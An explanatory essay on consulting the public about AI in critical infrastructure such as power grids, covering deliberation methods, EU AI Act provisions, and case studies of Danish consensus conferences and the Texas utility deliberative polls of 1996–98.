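# Public deliberation on deploying AI in critical infrastructure

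## What is being decided, and three ways to consult the public

Public deliberation is a form of consultation in which a group of ordinary residents, called a lay panel, learns about a public question, discusses it and gives a considered view. Governments have convened lay panels since the 1980s, on subjects from abortion law to clean energy, but few panels have considered how far AI should run critical infrastructure. Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure would quickly harm a whole society, such as electricity, water, transport, payments and essential public services.

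### What AI does in a control room, a bank and a government office

Operators in a grid control room match electricity supply to demand from moment to moment. They forecast demand, decide which power plants run and at what output (dispatch), and watch for failing equipment. AI now does part of this work. Two American power companies, NextEra and Santee Cooper, report savings of $20 million from AI that optimises dispatch and up to $100,000 an hour from better forecasts (Larson, 2026, *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments*). The US Energy Department is also paying for tools that would manage grid operations and support operators in real time (Larson, 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*). The change has been quick. In 2024, *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence by Electric Utilities*, by Slate, Parisot and colleagues, described an industry still running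 pilot programmes and urged care with generative AI in critical decisions made close to real time.

In a bank, AI scores loan applicants and answers customers. Since August 2026, EU banks have had to tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot. Clancy (2026) noted in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that this duty would remain in place despite the delay to other rules. AI may also decide which payments to hold as suspected fraud. An error in those decisions, repeated across millions of accounts, would be much more like a power cut than a refused loan is.

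In government offices, the least dramatic of the three settings, officials can use software to score applications for permits and licences. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) warns that bias in such tools can keep certain groups from public services altogether.

AI errors in office work and lending affect people one at a time, and each person can in principle appeal. But a grid error affects thousands of households at once, none of which applied for anything, and an appeal cannot restore their power. The public therefore has to exert most of its influence over AI in infrastructure before an error happens.

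### Five decisions inside one

"Should the grid use AI?" bundles together at least five decisions, and engineers can settle some parts of each.

Whether to automate at all is partly a matter of measurement. Tests can show whether the AI forecasts demand better than the old method and how often it goes badly wrong, but not whether a lower bill is worth a rare failure that nobody can explain. This trade-off is a practical concern. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports an expert's view that most utilities would be unable to retrace which data an AI system had used, what it did and why.

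The choice of goals is easiest to see in the arithmetic of dispatch. In a simplified form, the software looks for the plan with the lowest total of

*(cost of each plant's output, added over all plants) + (penalty v × power cut, added over all districts)*

while supply matches the remaining demand and no line carries more than its limit. Engineers can measure fuel costs, demand and line limits. The penalty v, which stands for how bad it is to cut off a given district, is another kind of number. Economists estimate it from what customers would pay to avoid a blackout, but that method can count a rich household's comfort for more than a poor household's heating. Somebody has to decide whether to accept it.

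In an emergency, v and the wiring determine who loses power. Suppose a line is overloaded by 100 megawatts. Cutting one megawatt in district A relieves the line by one megawatt, and cutting one in district B relieves it by 0.8. With equal penalties, the software cuts 100 megawatts in A and nothing in B, and it will do the same next time because the wiring has not changed. Getting half the relief from each district means cutting 50 megawatts in A and 62.5 in B, which is 12.5 megawatts more in total. An engineer can calculate that difference but has no special authority to decide whether fairness to A is worth the extra cuts.

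Time sets a hard engineering limit on human override. If a fault spreads in seconds, a person who must first read a screen cannot stop it, so the operator has to set the rule beforehand. The remaining choice is between the risk of overruling a machine that is right and the risk of deferring to one that is wrong. How many mistaken overrides to accept in order to avoid one mistaken deferral, and who is responsible for each kind of error, are questions of values. Slate and colleagues (2024) left the question of responsibility open.

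Withdrawal gets the least attention of the five. Engineers can check whether performance has drifted and whether staff can still run the system by hand, but they cannot say how many failures justify withdrawing it. Waiting also makes withdrawal harder, because staff lose skills and contracts get longer. New York's audit of AI use by utilities cited risk in a "growing dependency", according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

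Every one of these decisions therefore involves both values and engineering, which affects what a lay panel should be asked. Residents have a good deal to add on what v should reflect, but little on whether one forecasting model beats another. If they are not consulted on v, the risk is that a utility enters it as a default setting and calls it technical, and nobody outside the control room learns that there was a choice.

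### Three methods

The best known method is the citizens' assembly, a panel of roughly 40 to 150 lay people chosen by lot. They hear from experts, discuss the question in small groups with a facilitator, draft recommendations and vote on them. A citizens' jury is a smaller version, usually with 12 to 25 members. Usage varies, and DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* treats "jury", "panel" and "council" as local words for an assembly. It also cites an OECD count of 733 lay panels of this general kind between 1986 and October 2023.

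In a deliberative poll, a random sample of people, usually 150 or more, answers a questionnaire, receives briefing material, talks in small groups, questions experts and then answers the same questionnaire again. The result is the change in opinion. Good designs add a control group that answers both questionnaires at the same times without deliberating, so that researchers can subtract any change caused by the news in between. Participants do not have to agree on anything or write a report.

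In a consensus conference, about 12 to 16 lay people prepare together, write their own questions, put them to experts in a public hearing and then draft a joint statement. The format is distinctive because the lay members set much of the agenda.

| | Size | Selection | Duration | Output | Who uses the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | About 40 to 150 | By lot, usually with quotas | Several days, often over separate weekends | Written recommendations, with votes | The sponsor (the body that commissions and pays for the panel), usually a government or parliament |
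| Citizens' jury | Usually 12 to 25 | By lot, usually with quotas | Usually two to five days | Short report or verdict | The sponsor, often a local authority, regulator or research body |
| Deliberative poll | Usually 150 or more | Random sample | Usually one weekend | Change in opinion between two surveys | The sponsor, and the press |
| Consensus conference | About 12 to 16 | Volunteers, whom organisers pick for variety | Preparatory weekends, then a public event of several days | Joint statement | Parliament and the wider public debate |

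The methods suit different decisions. A poll works when the options are already prepared, such as two ways of sharing out a shortage, and the question is how many informed people would accept each. It works badly when the options themselves are in dispute. An assembly can write a rule on overrides that no one had proposed, though 40 people writing to a deadline tend to use general wording. A consensus conference probably fits best at the start, when the question is still whether to automate, but its 16 members are too few for its statement to serve as an estimate of public opinion.

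### The law in the European Union

The EU AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, does not require operators to use any method in the table. It does classify some infrastructure AI as high-risk, which brings duties on matters such as documentation, data quality and human oversight. Point 2 of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers safety components in the running of electricity, gas, heating and water supplies, road traffic, and critical digital infrastructure such as cloud computing centres. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, these are high-risk because a failure could endanger life and health on a large scale. Point 2 does not cover payments, though credit scoring appears elsewhere on the list.

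Article 27 would come close to requiring a public account of who stands to lose from AI in infrastructure, but it exempts infrastructure. It requires public bodies, private providers of public services and users of credit-scoring AI to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before first use. They must name the groups it is likely to affect, the specific risks of harm to them, and what will happen if those risks come true, and then notify the authority that supervises the market. The exemption is in the article's opening sentence, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 27* page, and covers systems in the area of Annex III, point 2. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the 2026 amendments to the Act changed only paragraphs 4 and 5 of the article, so the exemption stands. A bank that scores loan applicants must therefore write down whom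 its software may harm, but a grid operator whose software helps decide which district loses power has no such duty under Article 27. Even where the assessment is compulsory, the article's list of contents does not include asking the people affected.

The high-risk category is also narrower than it sounds. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) sets out three conditions from the Commission's draft guidelines: the system must be a safety component, it must serve one of the listed sectors, and its user must be an officially designated "critical entity". The 2026 amendment then excluded tools that serve only performance optimisation, efficiency or convenience. In the examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, AI that adjusts traffic lights to the traffic is high-risk, as is AI that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load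 distribution or shutdown. AI that forecasts electricity demand is not, so the category probably leaves out much of what utilities now report using.

One example in the Commission's draft guidelines is hard to defend. The Commission accepts that a malfunction in a system that forecasts grid imbalances could mislead market players, affect grid stability and disrupt supply, but it places the system outside the category because it sees no direct link to harm. Yet the amendment also added a paragraph under which any AI whose failure "would endanger health and safety" counts as a safety component. The Commission will have to reconcile this example with that paragraph in the final version.

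The EU has also delayed its rules for Annex III systems, which include infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Rules for AI inside regulated products now apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. Legislators cited late technical standards and slow national preparation as reasons. According to McCann FitzGerald, high-risk systems in use before December 2027 are exempt from the new duties unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030. A private operator that installs its system before December 2027 may therefore never face these rules. Existing EU law on the resilience and cybersecurity of infrastructure still binds grid operators, according to Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure*.

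In the United States, the federal energy regulator must ensure that practices directly affecting wholesale electricity rates are just and reasonable, and Slate and colleagues expected AI systems to fall under that power. This standard concerns what customers pay and gives little guidance on which customers lose supply.

### Assemblies on AI so far

The fullest recent example is the citizens' assembly on AI for French-speaking Switzerland, which met for four days in November 2025. Organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected residents. Of the 734 who answered a survey, 177 offered to take part, and a weighted lottery selected 40 members, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). The members wrote 20 proposals, including a federal AI office and an independent audit body. None concerns power grids, water or payments, but the preamble calls for limits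 on AI systems' capacity to decide autonomously. In Ireland, a parliamentary committee has twice asked for an assembly, first as one of 85 recommendations in its first interim report, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics*, and again in its second, on 9 June 2026. The committee's vice chair, James Geoghegan, argued for it mainly by citing jobs, online safety and public services in Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Connected by Data's campaign, *A Citizens' Track on AI Governance*, calls for community assemblies and global citizen deliberation to feed into international AI governance. The example closest to infrastructure is a jury in Brussels on AI that allocates scarce electricity.

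### Three tests

Any of these panels can fail in three separate ways, so there are three things to check.

*Is the input informed?* Members should understand the options and their drawbacks, including facts awkward for the sponsor, and hear from experts who disagree. The Swiss members rated the facilitators 9.7 out of 11 for taking opposing arguments into account, and left with a more favourable view of AI. Ratings and self-reports from 39 people cannot distinguish learning from persuasion. Testing knowledge before and after, with a control group, comes closer to doing so.

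*Is it legitimate?* A decision is legitimate if people who disagree with it have reason to accept it. Surveys measure whether they do accept it, which is a separate question. Legitimacy depends largely on who takes part and whether the decision is still open. The 177 Swiss volunteers were 2.5% of the people invited. They were more educated than the survey's respondents and less often on the political right. The lottery more than corrected the education gap and narrowed the political one. The organisers offered the proposals as a basis for debate, so no authority is obliged to respond to them.

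*Does it resist capture?* Capture is control of a panel's question, information, membership or result by a party with an interest in the outcome. The remit, meaning the question a panel receives and the limits on what it may discuss, is the easiest part to control, because a sponsor can leave out the decision it does not want to share. The next easiest is the information the panel receives. The EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, organised, hosted and co-funded the Swiss assembly, and its Marcel Salathé gave the opening expert presentation. The assembly proposed lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL among the possible recipients. This is weak evidence of steering, because 57% of the survey's respondents already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, and members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. Far fewer people would assume good faith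 if a grid operator ran a panel the same way, with its own engineer as the first expert and its own budget among the recommendations.

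## Danish consensus conferences on new technology, 1987 to 2011

Denmark's parliament set up the Danish Board of Technology (Teknologirådet) in 1986 to assess technology and encourage debate about it. From 1987 to 2011 the Board ran more than 20 consensus conferences, which put new technology before lay panels. None of the 22 held up to 2002 concerned AI. Six were about genes, and others dealt with electronic identity cards, information technology in transport, and road pricing. The Danish record is therefore evidence about the method, and any application to AI is an inference from older technologies.

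### The procedure

Denmark based its consensus conferences on the American "consensus development conferences", where panels of experts met from 1977 to assess medical technologies. The Danes replaced the experts with lay people (Hendriks, 2005, *Lay Citizen Deliberations*).

Recruitment began with letters to randomly selected adults (1,000, for example). From those who wanted to take part, the Board's staff picked 14 who differed as much as possible in age, gender, education, occupation and place of residence. The Co-Intelligence Institute's *Consensus Conference* reproduces the Board's own description of this process.

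Meanwhile the Board appointed a planning committee of six to eight specialists. *Experts on public trial* (Blok, 2007) reports that the committee approved the introductory reading, often written by a science journalist, and drew up a list of possible speakers. The lay members then met for two weekends. They got to know one another, studied the subject, wrote the questions for the conference and chose speakers from the committee's list.

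The panel wrote the questions, which gave it some protection against capture because nobody could keep an awkward question off the agenda. But the committee's list limited the choice of speakers, and the Board's governors chose the subject. For the 2002 programme, they took six of 172 suggestions, according to Heierbacher's *The Danish Board of Technology*.

The public conference lasted three days, or four in some versions. On the first day, 12 to 15 experts answered the panel's questions. The next morning the panel asked individual experts for more detail, and the audience could ask questions too. The panel then wrote without the experts and finished a first draft late that evening. Small groups revised the draft to find wording that everyone could accept. On the last day the panel presented its statement to the experts, the audience and the press. The experts could clear up misunderstandings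 and correct factual errors, but could not change the panel's opinions. The Board then sent the statement and the experts' papers to members of parliament.

The limit on corrections can be hard to apply. Suppose a panel wrote that AI "cannot be relied on in a blackout". An engineer with good test results would call that a factual error, while a resident might call it a judgement about acceptable risk. Some conferences handled such disputes by giving speakers a right of reply, after which the panel could revise its text or leave it unchanged. Hendriks put the cost of a conference at $70,000 to $200,000, for about eight days of panel work over three months.

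### What parliament did with the statements

The first conference, in 1987, considered gene technology in industry and agriculture. Afterwards parliament decided not to fund gene technology on animals in a research programme. The conference may have influenced this decision, but parliament was already wary of gene technology. In 1986 it had passed a law against releasing genetically engineered organisms into the environment except in special cases, according to The Scientist's *Danes Ban Genetic Release*. That law does not by itself explain the funding decision, because it dealt with release rather than research on animals. Crediting the conference with the decision would require knowing what members of parliament intended before the panel reported.

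Later successes raise the same difficulty. After a 1989 conference on food irradiation, parliament decided against it, except for dry spices. Heierbacher partly credits another conference for a 1992 ban on requiring blood tests from job applicants. The Board instead describes a ban on gene testing for employment and insurance. The two accounts probably concern the same reform, but they differ on what parliament banned. Hendriks adds that parties, expert committees and interest groups often recommend the same thing as the panel, so nobody can tell whose advice influenced the decision.

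Joss (1998), in *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, surveyed members of the Danish parliament by post, interviewed some of them in depth, and polled a representative sample of the public on whether they knew of the conferences. Heierbacher reports figures from an unnamed "recent European study" that fits the description of this survey. In that study, some 75% of members knew of consensus conferences, and about half of those had attended one. Only 13% of those who knew of the conferences, or about one in ten of all members, thought that they sometimes led to parliamentary discussion, debate or initiatives such as laws and guidelines.

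These figures measure what politicians believed, and politicians may prefer to present a decision as their own. Even so, 13% is low for a method run by an adviser to parliament, and the attendance figure rules out ignorance as the explanation. Timing was part of the problem. Heierbacher found that the Board's reports often arrived years before parliament took up an issue or a few months after it had decided. Joss concluded that lay participation should support elected institutions' assessment of technology and cannot replace it, and that it works better where civil society is strong. The regulator or utility would therefore need to schedule any panel on AI in the grid to take place before the contract is signed.

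### The 2003 conference on environmental economics

In May 2003 the Board asked a panel to examine how environmental economists put prices on things such as clean air, so that officials can compare the benefits of protecting them with the costs. This is the Danish case most similar to the penalty for cutting off a district in the dispatch calculation, because both the prices and the penalty express a value judgement as a number in a calculation.

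The discount rate is the clearest example. Economists use it to convert a future cost into a present one:

*present value = future cost / (1 + r)^t*

Here r is the yearly discount rate and t is the number of years. Damage of 1 million kroner in 100 years counts as about 52,000 kroner today if r is 3%, and about 2,900 kroner if r is 6%. People cannot determine which rate to use by measuring the damage more accurately.

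The subject was politically charged. The government that took office in 2001 wanted "more environment for money" and had founded an institute for cost-benefit analysis under Bjørn Lomborg, a statistician and critic of the environmental movement. The Board asked about the method's strengths and weaknesses rather than whether the panel was for or against it. Its briefing material began by assuming that environmental economics would gain influence. The panel concluded that the method could be a useful tool if certain conditions were met.

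Blok did not accuse the Board of bias, but thought that the framing probably helped to produce this answer. *The Danish consensus conference model in Switzerland and France* compares two panels from 1998, a Swiss one on electricity and society and a French one on genetically modified crops, and likewise traces much of a conference's democratic content to how organisers first frame the issue.

Nine of the 19 experts were economists, seven of them specialists in environmental economics. The others included natural scientists, political scientists, a conservationist and a representative of Denmark's Ethical Council. By Blok's account, the most effective critics were two people who understood the technique. One, a natural scientist, spoke about uncertainty and unidentified risks. The other, a sociologist, had worked with the surveys that economists use to put prices on nature. She proposed a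 discount rate of zero, knowing that this would wreck the calculation, and the economists had to argue about the rate in public. The panel's statement included their disagreement and repeated parts of her presentation almost word for word. General appeals to the value of nature made less impression.

The project's coordinator told Blok that panel members also lost some respect for the economists because of their "inability to listen to their concerns". Some economists complained afterwards that the panel "would not listen". The panel wanted analysts to publish their uncertainties, other disciplines to help design and check the studies, and politicians to set the goals. It also asked for an agreed discount rate, because it feared that experts working in private could manipulate the results by choosing their own. Residents can judge all of these demands without being able to do the calculations.

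Blok attended the public sessions, analysed the documents and interviewed the coordinator, but the panel deliberated in private and kept no record, so his account of who persuaded it rests largely on similarities between the testimony and the panel's statement. Some members may have already held the sociologist's general views and borrowed her wording. They are less likely to have already held a view on the discount rate, since few lay people do.

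The case suggests that a panel on AI in control rooms needs at least one speaker who has worked with dispatch software and is willing to dispute its assumptions. Engineers could easily dismiss an ethicist who cannot say where the penalty enters the calculation. Good speakers did not secure a political response in 2003, however. Parliament's environment group never discussed the statement, an omission the coordinator called unusual and disappointing. Blok attributes this to the government's prior commitment to environmental economics.

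### What consensus adds and what it hides

Lars Klüver, the Board's director, valued unanimity for its political weight. In *Consensus conferences and technological animals* (1998), he credited lay panels with "large political credibility" of a kind that a single academic can never have. Klüver had a stake in the method, but there is a good argument for his view. A minister who dislikes the result can side with the five if a panel splits nine to five, but has to explain what everyone missed if 14 people of different ages, trades and regions agree. When a panel seeks agreement, the majority also has to answer the last objector instead of outvoting them.

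*The Danish Consensus Conference* (2026), a critical evaluation of the format, treats consensus as the product of deliberation towards a shared understanding, not of a majority vote or negotiation. Blok thought the 2003 statement was most probably a product of negotiation and compromise. Outsiders cannot check this because the statement was drafted in private.

Conditional statements can hide much disagreement. Members can sign a "yes, but" whether they think the conditions are already met or never will be. The 1999 panel on genetically modified food also chose a middle position, very strict regulation without a complete ban, according to Participedia's *Danish Consensus Conference on Genetically Modified Foods* (2020). Members who draft late into the evening with the press due the next day have a strong reason to settle for compromise wording.

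This drawback is greatest when the decision is a matter of degree. In the earlier example of an overloaded line, equal relief from two districts required 12.5 megawatts of extra cuts. Fourteen people could all agree that the software must treat districts fairly and still split evenly on whether to accept those cuts. The operator could then choose any figure and cite the panel in support.

Blok went further, arguing that consensus may be too ambitious a goal on deeply contested subjects and that the conferences are more valuable as "expert dissent conferences" that bring disagreements among specialists into the open. This fits the 2003 case well, but a government that has to set a rule also needs to know what residents would accept. A workable compromise is to seek agreement on procedure, such as what an operator must publish, and to record votes and minority views on trade-offs. The resulting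 statement would have less force, but the operator could no longer interpret it as support for the figure it prefers.

### How the state-funded Board ended

On 15 November 2011 the parties in the Danish parliament agreed to add 300 million kroner to the following year's research reserve. They found part of the money by ending the Danish Board of Technology's grant, which was 10.5 million kroner in 2011. Both figures come from the research ministry's bill to abolish the Board, *Forslag til Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012). An act of 18 June 2012, published in Lovtidende as *Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012), abolished the Board as a public body.

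The decision to close the Danish Board of Technology met wide opposition. The ministry received 106 responses to its draft bill, most of them negative, and summarised them in *Kommenteret høringsoversigt til forslag om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012). In an open letter from their network, EPTA (2011), the directors of similar bodies across Europe urged parliament to reconsider. Many respondents wanted an international evaluation first, which the Board itself had requested in 2010 and 2011. The minister answered that an evaluation would not produce more money for research. He called the Board's expertise undisputed and said the closure reflected budget priorities and a wish to open the field to other providers.

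Weak demand is a more likely cause than political hostility to the Board. Nothing in these documents suggests that parliament was punishing it for an unwelcome statement, and the breadth of the agreement counts against a partisan motive. The Board's entry in EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* attributes a decline in calls for independent assessment to a decade of hardening division between left and right, and reports a marked fall in requests for parliamentary hearings.

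In its response to the draft bill, Teknologirådet's *Høringssvar vedr. udkast til lovforslag* (2011), the Board argued that its public grant had allowed its governors to start projects free of pressure from interested parties. But because the Board depended on one public funder, a single budget deal could end that freedom, and outside income did not protect it. Klüver (2011), in *Nedlæggelse af Teknologirådet*, a letter written the day after the deal, put the Board's new EU contracts for that year at more than 13 million kroner, which exceeded the grant. The ministry replied that such contracts could not cover running costs, partly because the EU usually expects recipients to contribute their own money.

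A non-profit foundation took over the Board's work on 20 June 2012. It is funded by commissions and has rules to keep its projects independent of the clients who pay for them. According to EPTA, it merged with another Danish participation organisation in 2023 and took the name Democracy X in 2024. The method survived, but the choice of subject now depends far more on finding a client. A utility might well pay for a panel on how to explain its AI to customers, but it has much less reason to pay for one on whether to switch the AI off.

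## Texas electricity customers and the deliberative polls of 1996 to 1998

Between 1996 and 1998, eight Texas electricity companies paid for deliberative polls on their investment plans, asking customers how to meet growing demand. The options were power plants, purchased power and energy saving, so any lesson for AI is an inference from older technology. But the sponsors were the kind of company that now buys AI for its control rooms, and supporters of the method credit the polls with helping to bring more than 1,000 megawatts of renewable power to an oil state.

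### Why the utilities asked

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 373* (1995) required companies that generated electricity to file a ten-year resource plan every three years. The state regulator, the Public Utility Commission, could define how the public took part. When a plan proposed to acquire new resources, the commission also had to judge whether the public had been able to help develop it. That is a stronger duty than the EU AI Act places on grid operators. According to UT Austin's *Houston residents show dramatic shift in opinion about future energy sources* (1998), the commission went further and told utilities to consult scientific samples of customers who had first been given time to learn about the issues.

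The older methods did not meet that standard. Focus groups were too small to be representative, and public meetings drew mainly people with a lot at stake, according to Luskin, Fishkin and Plane (1999) in *Deliberative Polling and Policy Outcomes*. Dennis Thomas, a former chairman of the commission, suggested the deliberative poll. He was by then a consultant to Central and South West, the parent of three of the eight utilities, according to Jones (1997) in *Educated Opinions*. James Fishkin, the political scientist who invented the method, had until then thought of it only as a way to examine public policy.

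### How each poll ran

Each company began with an advisory committee of utility staff and interest groups, including consumer advocates, environmentalists, the oil industry and large industrial users. The committee approved the questionnaire, the briefing material and the expert panels. Its members had to agree that the material treated every viewpoint fairly, but they could disagree about energy. For the first poll, held in Corpus Christi in June 1996, this process took three months and several rewrites, and produced a 16-page newspaper and a 17-minute video.

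Interviewers then telephoned random numbers and gave the questionnaire to 850 to 1,500 residential customers. At the end of the call they invited people to a "town meeting", offering $50 for agreeing to come and another $100 to $150 for staying to the end. Between 170 and 232 people attended each meeting.

The first meeting took a weekend, and the later ones were shorter. Participants split at random into groups of 12 to 20, each with a trained moderator, and prepared questions for panels of experts and advocates. Members of the commission answered questions at most of the meetings. At the end, everyone filled in the original questionnaire again.

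### What 200 people can represent

A random sample is never an exact copy of the population, and a short calculation shows how far off it is likely to be. Count each yes as 1 and each no as 0. If a share p of all customers would answer yes, the variance of one answer is p(1 − p), and the variance of the average of n independent answers is p(1 − p)/n. The square root of that figure is the standard error. About 95% of random samples fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true share. Nobody knows p in advance, so pollsters assume the worst case, p = 0.5, where p(1 − p) reaches its maximum of 0.25:

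*margin of error = 1.96 × √(0.25 / n)*

A random sample of 200 people has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way at 95% confidence (1.96 × √(0.25/200) ≈ 0.069). The margin was 7.5 points for the smallest Texas meeting and 6.4 for the largest. The telephone surveys, which averaged about 1,160 people, had a margin of 2.9 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many people. A sample of 16, the size of a large Danish consensus conference, would have a margin of 24.5 points even if organisers had chosen the participants at random.

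The formula covers only random sampling error, and most of the people the Texas pollsters approached never attended the meeting. In Corpus Christi they tried to interview 3,039 people, reached 1,246 and brought 216 to the meeting, or 7% of the original 3,039. Luskin and colleagues called this "cause for concern" and compared attendees with people who answered the telephone survey but stayed at home. The two groups differed significantly on only 6% of the policy questions, close to the 5% expected by chance. This is reassuring about the second stage of recruitment, but the comparison excludes the majority who never completed the telephone survey.

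### What changed

*Listening to Customers* (Lehr, Guild and colleagues, 2003), a report for the US government's National Renewable Energy Laboratory, compiled the results of the eight polls. The table draws mainly on its figures and shows the range across the polls unless it gives an average.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Renewables should be the utility's first option | 48% to 71% | 16% to 58% |
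| Energy efficiency should be the first option | 5% to 25% | Higher in every poll, up to 50% |
| Would pay something extra for wind and solar | 52% on average | 84% on average |
| Median extra monthly payment for renewables | $0 to $5 | $1.50 to $6.50 |
| Only volunteers should pay for renewables (income under $25,000) | 36% | 28% |
| Only volunteers should pay for renewables (income over $50,000) | 25% | 22% |

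Lehr and colleagues put the lowest "before" median payment at $1. The table starts at $0 because EDF, an environmental group that took part, gives $0 for Houston in *Clean Energy for the Energy Capital of the United States*, and UT Austin also says that most people there would at first pay nothing.

Renewables were already the favourite option when interviewers first telephoned Texans, and deliberation made people more realistic about them. By the end of the Corpus Christi poll, only 16% still ranked renewables first, while 46% chose efficiency and 29% chose a new fossil fuel plant. Luskin and colleagues thought that participants had learned how costly and unreliable large-scale renewable power would have been at the time. Support for fossil fuel plants and for importing power also rose in all three of the 1996 polls. Even so, more people than before wanted some renewable power in the mix,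 and more were willing to pay for it.

According to *Consumer Opinions from Other Parts of the Nation*, a review of energy surveys, the first-choice question in Houston and El Paso began "Assuming the cost is the same". Houston's 58% for renewables therefore shows what people wanted when price was not a factor. Other questions asked what people would pay, but Lehr and colleagues treated the answers only as a measure of relative preference, because people spend less than they promise in surveys. The mean offer for wind and solar in Houston was $10.93 a month, but the median was $6.50, because a few people named large sums.

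Customers in four of the polls leaned towards charging everybody. In the small groups, they argued that a small addition to every bill would build much more than voluntary payments could. Deliberation raised the share who wanted to spread at least some of the cost from 67% to 81% among people who had been to graduate school, and from 29% to 36% among those who had not finished high school. The gap between the two groups therefore grew from 38 points to 45. A poll on how AI should share out a power shortage would also need to publish its results by education, because an average would hide a split between the people who write such rules and the people who may lose supply under them.

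### Stable values, changing choices

Lehr and colleagues concluded from the eight polls that participants' values stayed fairly stable while their choices among energy options changed. For example, 69% to 75% thought global warming was a serious or somewhat serious problem before the meetings, and the figures were similar afterwards. A plausible explanation is that the new information was about the options, so someone who wanted clean and affordable power could switch from wind farms to better insulation without giving up either aim.

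The contrast between values and policy views is weaker than it sounds, though. When Luskin and colleagues tested each question separately, about half of the value questions in the three 1996 polls showed a statistically significant change, almost the same proportion as for policy questions. Most of the changes in values were small, with the main exception being low cost. The importance of using the cheapest fuel, rated from 0 to 10, fell by more than a point in all three polls. In Houston, the share who called lowest cost the most important goal fell from 42% to 33%, while the share who chose protecting the environment rose from 23% to 30%. Those two shifts are not much larger than the margin of error, but they fit the pattern. Low cost is also the value that conflicts most directly with paying extra for renewables, so in this case people changed their priorities as well as their choices.

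Participants also rated having few outages as important both before and after deliberating. However, Lehr and colleagues watched more than 100 small-group discussions and did not notice anyone debating it. They suspected that people took a reliable supply for granted. The polls therefore offer little evidence on how residents would weigh a rare blackout against a lower bill, which is the trade-off that AI in a control room raises.

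### What people learned

Scores on factual questions rose by an average of 22 percentage points across the eight polls, and gains ranged from 13 points in El Paso to 37 in Dallas. In Corpus Christi, the share who knew which energy source produced most of the utility's electricity went from 20% to 68%, and the share who knew which agency regulated rates went from 25% to 75%. Some scores fell. After a day and a half of discussion, the share of Houston customers who could name the group that used the most electricity dropped from 70% to 58%.

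These tests had two to seven questions each and measured knowledge of facts more than understanding of trade-offs. Luskin and colleagues also checked whether people who scored better at the end had changed their minds more than others who started from the same view. On fossil fuel plants, better-informed participants moved less towards building them. On efficiency, which saw the biggest rise, knowledge made no significant difference. Participants may have learned something the test did not cover, or followed a persuasive speaker or others in their group.

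The eight polls gave similar results with 231 experts, 141 of whom appeared only once, so a persuasive speaker is a less likely explanation for the changes in opinion. But repetition cannot rule out a slant shared by all eight polls, which offered much the same options and had some of the same organisers. The polls also had no control group. Luskin and colleagues replied that nothing in the news could have caused the changes, which is reasonable for a subject that most people seldom thought about.

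### From town meetings to wind farms

The first link in the chain is the best documented. Utilities wrote customers' preferences into the plans they filed with the commission, and the settlements that followed tended to include renewable investments that all customers paid for. When opponents challenged a wind farm that would add 25 to 50 cents to monthly bills, the Corpus Christi utility consulted its poll participants again, more than a year after they had met. They found the plan acceptable and thought the company might do more. However, the utility was defending its own project, and it asked whether the charge was too much, too little or about right, which presupposed that the wind farm would be built.

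The second link is the regulators who attended. Ron Lehr, who moderated the Corpus Christi session and later became lead author of the laboratory's report, described one exchange 15 years afterwards to the journalists Galbraith and Price for their book *The Great Texas Wind Rush*. As he remembered it, Pat Wood, the commission's chairman, told a participant that the market would supply renewable power if people wanted it. The man slammed his hand on the podium, the audience growled, and Wood answered, "If that's how you feel we'll have to do something about it." Wood told Galbraith and Price that the change in opinion "really opened my eyes".

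A 1999 act of the legislature opened the retail electricity market to competition and required 2,000 MW of new renewable capacity by 2009, including 400 MW by 2003. Hurlbut (2008) wrote in *A Look Behind the Texas Renewable Portfolio Standard* that the state's political leaders gave the polls great weight. Wind capacity rose from 180 MW in 1999 to 1,096 MW in 2002. The resource-planning duty that had produced the polls did not last, and accounts of the new market describe no comparable duty to consult customers.

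### How much the polls caused

Some claims about the influence of the polls and customers' preferences are very strong. *Energy Choices* (2010), a leaflet from Fishkin's Center for Deliberative Democracy, presents the state's lead in wind power as a result of the polls. *What Texans want from their electric utility*, a conference paper from the consultancy Virtus Energy Research Associates, credits customers' preferences "more than any other factor" for nearly $200 million of projects due by summer 1999. According to the Austin Chronicle's *Winds of Change*, the same consultancy advised the legislature in 1999.

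Several facts count against giving the polls most of the credit. Political support came before the first poll. Governor George W. Bush had told Wood to "get smart on wind", and by spring 1996 the renewable energy industry's newsletter was reporting that Bush wanted agency heads to pay attention to the subject. The renewable requirement also passed as part of the competition act, where it helped to win over environmental groups. Hurlbut, a former economist at the commission, thought it would almost certainly have failed as a separate bill in 1999.

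Price was also a factor, since bids for new renewable projects were already competitive with fossil fuel plants. West Texas had excellent wind, and a federal tax credit made it cheaper to exploit. Developers passed the target for 2003 well ahead of time, which suggests that they were responding to more than the law. McGrath (2020), in *Deliberative Polling and the Rise of Wind Power in Texas*, adds that ranchers and oil producers saw wind as a way to make money. Lehr and colleagues themselves called it "disingenuous" to credit the polls alone.

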